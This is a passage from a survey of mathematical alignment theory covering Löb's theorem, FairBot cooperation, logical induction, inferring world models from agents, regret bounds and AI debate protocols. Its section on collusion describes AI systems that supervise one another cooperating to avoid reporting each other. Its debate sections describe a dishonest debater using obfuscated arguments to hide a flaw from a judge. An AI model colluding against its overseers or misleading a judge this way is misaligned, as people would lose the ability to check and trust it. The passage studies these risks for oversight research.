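Now let φ be "this action is safe". If the agent and its successor both use PA, the agent can prove "if the successor proves φ, then φ" only for actions it can already prove safe by itself. The agent could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the last. However, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and deductive power never falls below a set level.

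*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it.

Capable agents may not rely on proof at all, since people trust their colleagues without it. The usual reply is that small errors add up. If each self-modification had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an agent's goals, a billion self-modifications would corrupt them about 1,000 times. Amin makes a more modest proposal in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, where a program may modify itself only if the change comes with a proof.

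*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows up Stuart Armstrong's remark that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. It sketches a proof about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. If its rewards depend only on how it behaves, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it never has to trust a later decision either, because it has already made all its decisions.

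An agent that decides one situation at a time can fall into a trap. Suppose it must choose twice between a green and a red button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, red has the higher expected reward, and the agent may end up with $5. It could earn $10 by rewriting itself to always press green. Demski and colleagues could prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself only by assuming that these traps don't occur, an assumption they consider unjustified. They say the theory is far from giving practical advice.

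### FairBot

Löb's theorem can also help programs to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | you 0, other 3 |
| You defect | you 3, other 0 | 1 each |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once both defect, although both would do better if both cooperated.

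The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two copies cooperate, and neither designer gains by switching to another program. But CliqueBot defects against a version of itself with one extra comment.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem bound to defect, because each needs a proof about the other. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof that both cooperate has four steps:

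1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot cooperates, so □A → B.
2. In the same way, □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. PA can verify the first three steps from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

The self-modifying agent had trouble because PA cannot prove □φ → φ in general. Here the programs' code makes this implication provable for one particular sentence, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that sentence.

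No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent will too, so exploiting it would require PA to prove something false. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system.

FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, and the result depends on this asymmetry. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider the reverse program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as the one showing that two copies of FairBot cooperate, with the actions swapped.

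FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It searches for this proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only when its search for a proof fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails without proving its own consistency.

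PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it is not the best possible program. Barasz and colleagues found that for any two programs of this general type that behave differently, a third program of the same type cooperates with one and defects against the other. They also stress that the setting is artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly very long computations.

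### The length of the proofs

No computer can run the original FairBot, because it searches proofs of unlimited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) analysed a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do against each other, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. A bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate once k is large enough. AI later found a gap in the proof, and a repaired argument now exists.

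The theorem does not specify how large k has to be, which matters because the search grows exponentially with k. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. Levine lists this as open problem MAIS-01: given a proof of □P → P with k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would make it possible to calculate a k large enough for Critch's result. One suggested first step is to find the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system.

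Suppose the bounded FairBot plays an opponent that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within k characters, that it is facing one particular program other than FairBot. The opponent's search fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove within k characters that a search of that length fails. Duclaux and colleagues showed that a proof this short would yield another proof, about n symbols long, that the system contains no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. Nobody knows whether such short proofs of consistency exist, so the outcome of this match is unknown.

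Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of how the bounded FairBot and its reverse act when they play each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other without changing the length of any proof, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot cannot be exploited, so it must defect while its reverse cooperates. They checked their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step.

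### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also predict an opponent by running its code. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on a solution Oesterheld published in 2019. In Oesterheld's solution, the program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. If ε is 5%, a match between two copies takes 19 nested simulations on average and always ends in cooperation.

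This program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates 5% of the time with a program that always defects. But the defector earns only 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 points on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Simulation also works when the opponent is a large neural network, even though proving anything about its behaviour may be difficult or impossible.

The simple method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation each program runs, and each simulated copy receives a shorter remaining sequence, so the process ends.

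Programs that simulate each other and share random numbers can sustain any achievable result in which every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything that programs like CliqueBot can.

### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation between AI systems can harm people. Developers may use one AI system to check another's work, and both systems could better achieve their own goals if neither reported the other. Levine warns that AI agents able to read each other could collude in ways that people can neither match nor detect.

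Duclaux and colleagues studied how much the agents would need to know about each other to cooperate. They varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity each of eight simple programs could remove. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. When the programs could remove 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and in simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population moved to that equilibrium.

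The exact threshold depends on the programs chosen and on a convention for matches with unknown outcomes. None of the programs resembles a language model, but the experiment gives developers a reason to limit what AI systems that supervise one another can learn about each other.

### Prices for unproved sentences

An agent often has to act before it can find a proof, and ordinary probability theory gives it no way to work out how confident to be in the meantime. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

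*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard and explains it as a stock market. Each sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. Every day the reasoner sets new prices while a slow process proves more theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It must run in polynomial time, so its computing time cannot grow too fast as the days pass. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

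Suppose two claims cannot both be true, but the reasoner prices each at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and later pay out at most $1, for a sure profit of at least 20 cents. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with new pairs of claims, the profits would have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such pairs consistently, even before it can prove or refute either claim.

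Self-reference could still leave the market without a stable price. The sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy, and false at any other price, so a trader should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between, which lets the market settle.

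They gave an algorithm that meets the standard and proved that every logical inductor has several useful properties:

- its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit;
- it learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if the digits are hard to predict;
- it learns what its own current probabilities are, and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

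This kind of self-trust avoids Löb's obstacle because it does not require the reasoner to prove that its own proofs are sound.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. A logical inductor still meets the definition if its prices are altered on any finite number of days, so the definition alone guarantees nothing about its beliefs on a particular day.

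### MIRI's record

MIRI's researchers helped produce the work on tiling, FairBot, bounded proofs and logical induction. Some of the theorems are surprising, but they all concern idealised programs (level 1), and none explains what training produces in a neural network. MIRI's leaders gave up on finishing the research for lack of time.

Critics add that many of the problems were badly defined or too hard. Programs are so varied that few general theorems about them are possible, and no algorithm can answer every question about what programs will output. Mathematicians usually make progress by studying objects with more structure. The record supports this criticism, since the threshold for two bounded FairBots is still unknown ten years after Critch's paper, and *Understanding Trust* offered only sketches twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed the tiling problem.

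Other problems were not clearly defined. One was what a FairBot playing against its copy would earn if it defected while the copy cooperated. The programs' code makes that outcome logically impossible, so the question is what would follow from a contradiction. Agents seem to need answers to such questions to compare actions, but nobody has satisfactorily defined a correct answer. One former MIRI researcher now sees alignment as more of a conceptual problem than a mathematical one.

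Defenders of this early theory reply that it identified problems that machine-learning researchers later took up, even where it did not solve them. AI may also make it easier to prove things about programs. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean for Duclaux and colleagues in about two months, although the researchers chose the definitions and the statements to prove.

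## Probability and causality: what an agent believes and can learn

Logicians can reason about FairBot because they have its code. A trained agent's code is a list of weights, which does not show what the agent believes. Researchers have read some beliefs from the internal activity of small networks. They can also infer beliefs from behaviour, and several theorems describe how much they can learn this way when the agent is competent and the experimenter knows its goal.

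### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects without forming a loop. It also has a table for each variable, giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete state of the world. An intervention replaces one variable's table with a value or rule chosen from outside the model and leaves the other tables unchanged.

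Suppose fires break out on 1% of days, every fire makes smoke, and other sources make smoke on 1% of the remaining days. Someone who sees smoke should raise the probability of a fire from 1% to about 50%, but someone who makes smoke with a machine should leave it at 1%, because the machine replaces only the table for smoke. A model with the arrow reversed, from smoke to fire, could fit the daily records equally well, but it would wrongly predict that smoke machines start fires.

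Levine uses a thermostat to connect interventions with agency. If someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to track what each mechanism does.

### Inferring a causal model from decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their setting, an agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score from a known utility function. Experimenters can fix a variable at some value, flip or shift it, hide some of the agent's observations, or choose among such changes at random. They tell the agent what they did. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible in the altered world.

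If the regret is at most δ under every such intervention, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small, though the model may omit weak causal links. The result fails in rare cases, such as when a variable changes how widely the utility varies but not its average.

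The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent chooses between treatments A and B and scores 1 if the patient recovers. A hidden variable determines which treatment can work. A cures 90% of patients when the variable is 1 and nobody when it is 0, while B cures 60% when it is 0 and nobody when it is 1. The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α. A's expected score is then 0.9α and B's is 0.6(1 − α), so an optimal agent switches from B to A where

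0.9α = 0.6(1 − α), which gives α = 0.4.

An experimenter who did not know the cure rates could learn their ratio from this switch, because (1 − α)/α = 1.5. The ratio alone does not determine the rates, since 45% and 30% would give the same switch.

Another pair of interventions can determine the cure rates. With probability β, the experimenter arranges that B would cure the patient and A would not. Otherwise, the experimenter sets the hidden variable to 1. Overall, A cures the patient with probability 0.9(1 − β) and B with probability β, so the agent switches from A to B at β ≈ 0.474. The two treatments are equally good at that point, so A's cure rate is β/(1 − β), or 90%, and the earlier ratio gives 60% for B. Repeating this with other pairs of interventions recovers the rest of the model.

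An imperfect agent that may lose up to 0.03 of expected score can switch anywhere between α = 0.38 and α = 0.42, so the experimenter learns only that the ratio lies between about 1.4 and 1.6.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already been treated. The doctor cannot experiment on them, so has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. The theorem implies that a medical AI that coped equally well with every such change would need similar knowledge.

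This condition is demanding. The trained agent in CoinRun performed badly after an intervention as simple as moving the coin. The theorem also excludes games like CoinRun, because it covers only decisions that do not change the variables the score depends on.

A converse theorem shows that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions for any utility that depends on the same variables. An agent that performs well under all these interventions therefore has the information needed to pursue quite different goals in the same world.

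### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change the world. The world has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current one, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, sometimes with a choice between two sequences. Its chance of achieving any such goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

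An agent's choice of goal can reveal a probability. Suppose a lever sometimes jams, and the agent can aim for either more than k jams in 100 pulls or at most k. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If the lever jams 30% of the time, a good agent switches from the first goal to the second as k rises past about 30. The number of jams typically varies by about 4.6 around 30, so an agent that makes mistakes may switch when k is a few jams too low or too high. Over 10,000 pulls, the number varies by about 46 around 3,000, which is only about half a percentage point, compared with 4.6 points over 100 pulls.

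This is why longer goals reveal a more accurate model. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, Richens and colleagues proved that an experimenter can calculate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.065 when n is 101 and 0.0065 when n is 10,001. For an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the bound is still about 0.02 when n is 10,001. At a fixed δ, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

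The bound is much less useful for rare events, and a safety engineer may care most about rare accidents. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing about the probabilities, because one policy can be optimal for all such goals whatever the probabilities are.

In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n when the agents performed well on average on long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world's state or act partly at random, though the model recovered from random agents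 is less accurate.

Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check plans in environments people do not understand. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it could work even if the weights are private. But the agent has to pursue the goals the overseers give it.

### What behaviour leaves open

Both theorems assume that the experimenter knows the agent's goal, but in alignment that goal is often uncertain. In the treatment example, an agent also switches at 0.4 if it believes that each treatment cures 60% of the patients it can help but values a recovery under A 1.5 times as much as one under the other treatment. An agent with the original beliefs also switches at 0.4 if it wants patients to stay ill and always picks the option that serves this goal worst.

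Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to separate its goals from its beliefs and way of deciding. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Inferring the agent's goals therefore also requires assumptions about what it wants or how rational it is.

Even the form of a goal is an assumption. Economists rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: an agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility. One condition rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, instead represents a goal as a probability distribution over the observations an agent wants. In Levine's example, a creature that expects a body temperature of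 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The logarithm of an observation's probability under this distribution can serve as its utility, but the creature also values information for its own sake. An experimenter who overlooked this could mistake the creature's curiosity for a false belief about which action yields the most utility.

False beliefs pose another problem for the theorems. An experimenter can learn how the world actually works from a competent agent's choices, but a delivery drone with a faulty map is not competent. Richens and colleagues show that their method would recover the agent's own model, true or false, if the agent acted nearly optimally according to it. This could expose the faulty map, but the experimenter would have to know that the drone's mistakes came from its map and not from poor planning.

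The theorems also do not establish how the agent works internally. A policy "contains" a world model in the sense that someone could calculate the model from the policy, but the agent may not store that model in any recognisable form or use it to plan.

These are level 1 results, and they assume that the experimenter can make unlimited queries and learn exactly how the agent would respond to each. In open problem MAIS-02, each experiment instead yields just one action from an agent that may act at random. The problem is to find how many experiments are needed to determine the causal diagram and its tables to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. Levine suggests starting with diagrams of two yes-or-no variables.

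People would also need to understand the variables in an extracted model. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other. For example, after a thousand flips of a biased coin, two observers could each summarise what they have learned as the coin's bias. In his theory of condensation, Sam Eisenstat studies how concepts form out of what an agent can predict. If such conditions hold for a powerful AI, people could express its concepts in their own terms.

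### When the truth lies outside the model

An agent can learn the truth only if it can represent it. Most guarantees about learning assume a realisable problem, in which one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this assumption unrealistic in the physical world, because describing the world exactly would take far more computation than the agent has.

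Bayes' rule can give bad results when every hypothesis being considered is false. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that a coin lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each flip multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of one hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 flips, heads or tails is typically ahead by about 100 flips, so the learner gives odds of around 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis over the other, and chance determines which one.

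Theorists can drop the assumption. One approach requires the learner only to find the hypothesis with the smallest error. Another lets the world change arbitrarily and measures the learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Keeping regret low can be infeasible when decisions have lasting effects, because in some such worlds the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

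Imprecise probability, the approach that Kosoy and Appel use, replaces a single distribution with a set of them. The hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60% is true of the fair coin, whereas both of the learner's original hypotheses were false. The agent works out the lowest expected reward that each action has under any distribution in the set, then takes the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

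*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. People usually value a bet on the first urn more, whichever colour they bet on. A single probability can't explain this, because it would make the values of the red and black bets add up to $100 for either urn. If someone allows any chance of red between 40% and 60% for the unknown urn, each bet on it has a worst-case value of $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

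In the learning problem, the agent does not know which set of distributions is correct for each action. Each time, nature can choose any distribution in the correct set, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. The agent's regret is the reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the sets minus the reward it earns.

One of Kosoy's examples is a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day to reduce waiting. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema varies unpredictably with the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. The program can learn the average total and plan for the worst-case split. Over N days, its regret grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average daily regret shrinks towards zero.

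### A bound for agents that plan

Appel and Kosoy extended this to episodes in which each action affects the next state. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they proved that an algorithm can keep its regret within

H√(S³AT),

up to constants and logarithms. With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, this is 2,000√T. The expected total reward in an episode is at most about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until there have been more than four million episodes. After 100 million, it allows an average regret of 0.2 per episode. The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better for large T.

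The algorithm learns from a prediction market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's forecast lies far outside its set. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can therefore profit forever, so the forecasts must eventually agree with every true hypothesis. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward, so the overestimates cannot last. The agent then chooses actions that either yield high reward or help distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

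An agent that plans for the worst case would have little reason to do anything if it accepted every possibility, but it can benefit from whatever regularities its hypotheses describe, without having to describe everything else. Several hypotheses about sets can be true at once, unlike competing exact distributions. If both "at least 40% red" and "at least 45% red" are true and the agent can represent both, its regret bound also applies to the second, stricter one.

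The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound. This matters because limited computation was the reason for giving up realisability. The bound is another level 1 result. It applies to worlds with few states, and nobody has shown that a neural network learns in this way.

### Kosoy's research programme

Kosoy and Appel's wider theory, infra-Bayesianism, is meant to fix a flaw in AIXI, an ideal agent that assumes the world is simpler than itself. The thesis on bandits covered only choices without lasting consequences, and the paper with Appel added planning within episodes. The problem is harder for a long-lived agent in a world it cannot reset, because the agent may make a mistake that later learning cannot undo.

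In late 2025, Kosoy described other parts of the programme in lectures at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. One concerned Newcomb's paradox, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more than the closed box alone, yet people who take only the closed box end up richer. AI agents may face such situations if others can predict them from their code. Kosoy models the problem with a variant of sets of distributions and thinks this removes the confusion, or at least reduces it.

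Another lecture presented efficient algorithms for predicting sequences. The number of mistakes they make depends on a measure of the sequence's complexity. The algorithms address the lack of efficient methods for learning sophisticated models, though so far only for sequences without randomness.

Kosoy also wants to define goals in terms of the world instead of what the agent observes. An agent whose goal is a camera image of a clean room could satisfy it by putting a photograph in front of the lens. In Kosoy's framework, formal computational realism, reality consists of information about which computations give which results, and an agent's beliefs and goals are about that information. This work has not yet produced the definition of an aligned agent that Kosoy is looking for. The regret bounds apply to whatever reward function the agent has, including a harmful one.

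### Learning from many requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) starts from the difficulty of expressing what people want as a single reward. Its framework, Aligned-PAC, extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. It replaces the single objective with a large population of "proxies", or specific requirements, each with its own loss, source of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. The aim is a low probability of failing a requirement drawn at random from the population.

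They use a self-driving car that imitates human drivers to show the danger of judging a model by its average loss alone. Suppose model A's loss is 0.001 lower than model B's in routine scenes, but 10 higher on a hazard that appears once in 100,000 scenes. Model A's overall loss is then about 0.0009 lower, although it is the more dangerous driver. If the hazard has its own requirement, model A fails it, and no improvement in routine scenes can compensate.

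To test a finished model, developers can draw new requirements and reject the model if it fails any of them. Suppose they want at most a 5% chance of accepting a model that misses more than 1% of requirements by over 0.1, where losses run from 0 to 1. Drawing 600 requirements and testing each on 35 new examples, 21,000 in all, is enough. These numbers do not depend on the size of the model. A good model may still fail by chance if its loss is close to a threshold. Developers who retrain a model after a failure need a fresh set of requirements.

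Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly increases the weight of requirements the model handles badly, trains again, and then chooses at random among all the models it produced. The method provably satisfies every training requirement on average, provided that one model could satisfy them all by some margin and that ordinary training works well for any weighting. With 1,000 requirements, a usable margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 32,000 rounds of training, although fewer might be enough in practice.

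They leave open how many requirements a learner must be trained on before it will probably satisfy the rest. A simple argument gives an answer for a finite list of possible models, but the number grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights and an accuracy of 0.01, the number is about 55 trillion. Ordinary learning theory has the same problem with large networks.

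An answer would still cover only the kinds of requirement in the population. Developers could use AI to write more requirements, but many near-copies add little, and the AI may overlook the same cases that its developers do. For example, if the coin is at the end of the level in every test, an agent that has learned to run to the right will pass them all.

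## Complexity theory: checking a system stronger than the checker

Testing a model against thousands of requirements works only if someone can tell whether it has met each one. People cannot do this reliably for a very large program or a long legal contract. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, offers some hope, because a weak checker can sometimes verify the claims of a much stronger party.

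A colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The tester hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof between a verifier (the tester) and a prover (the friend).

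### What a debate can settle

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources they need:

- P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- NP contains those where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku.
- PSPACE contains those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limit on the number of turns.

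In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using two competing AI systems to help a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

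Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. In each round she must divide her total between two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong:

1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob picks 8 to 15.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15.
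3. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob picks 14 and 15.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime but 15 is. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

If a total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, so Bob can trace the error to a single number, where the judge will catch it. If Alice starts with the true total, she can answer every question truthfully and Bob never finds a false claim. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds, although the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end.

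Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof relies on writing the problem as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns, and the answer is yes exactly when Alice can make the judge say yes, whatever Bob plays. With no moves, the judge can answer only questions in P. One move by Alice extends this to NP, and a polynomial number of alternating moves extends it to PSPACE.

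This is a level 1 theorem. It assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows the required procedure without error. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for its output and two inputs. With a billion gates, the total rises from 23 bits to 33. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.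 It too assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Limiting the honest debater's work

In the prime-counting debate, an honest Alice would need to know exactly how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. More generally, the original protocol can require an honest debater to do an exponential amount of work, which no real AI system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this.

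Debate protocols treat human judgement as a black box, which the debaters and the judge can query but for which nobody has a formula. Shamir's theorem fails in this setting because its proof needs a formula to turn the calculation into algebra. Lance Fortnow describes a recent example in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. It is a black box for which interactive proofs with one prover cannot check even everything that a quantum computer can solve quickly. In debate, competition between two provers makes up for the missing formula.

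Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which need human judgement. Alice, one of two debaters, writes out all the steps. Bob, the other, points to one he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

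People do not always agree, so another version lets judgements be uncertain. Suppose an AI system is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one as flawed. Alice must estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

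Small errors in these estimates can add up, so a shift of one thousandth at each of 1,000 steps could completely change the final answer. The theorem therefore assumes a limit K on the task's sensitivity, meaning that if no judgement's probability changes by more than x, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kx. The number of human judgements then grows as K² and does not depend on T. But the constant factor is so large that even with K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. A proof designed to keep the constant small would presumably require far fewer.

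The theorem also requires an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and debaters that can accurately predict human judgement. It does not cover questions that people consistently get wrong. On those questions, training would reward a debater for giving the wrong answer that people would accept, which is why honesty is so hard to train.

### Flaws too costly to find

A dishonest debater can also break an easy question into hard ones. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, and under the rules Bob must say which, but he can only guess if the number is too hard to factor.

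Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making Alice write out the entire argument in a form people can check, but then the debaters can't save work by spelling out only the disputed part.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make Alice find the error instead:

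1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge.

In the example, Bob can give each of the million claims a probability of 0.999999. This allows for one false claim, which is enough to defeat Alice's argument. The correct probability for the false claim is zero, but Alice cannot find that claim any more easily than Bob can, and Bob wins if neither can find it.

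The protocol also rejects some true arguments. If the number really were prime, the right probabilities would all be 1 instead of 0.999999, and a difference of one in a million is too small to settle a question that depends on human judgement. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. In a debate about a computer program, she could offer many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test would matter little.

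The theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that people could check step by step. An honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable parts can beat any estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover of comparable computing power, even one that uses unstable arguments. The second guarantee assumes that the prover's strategy is fixed before the estimator adapts to it.

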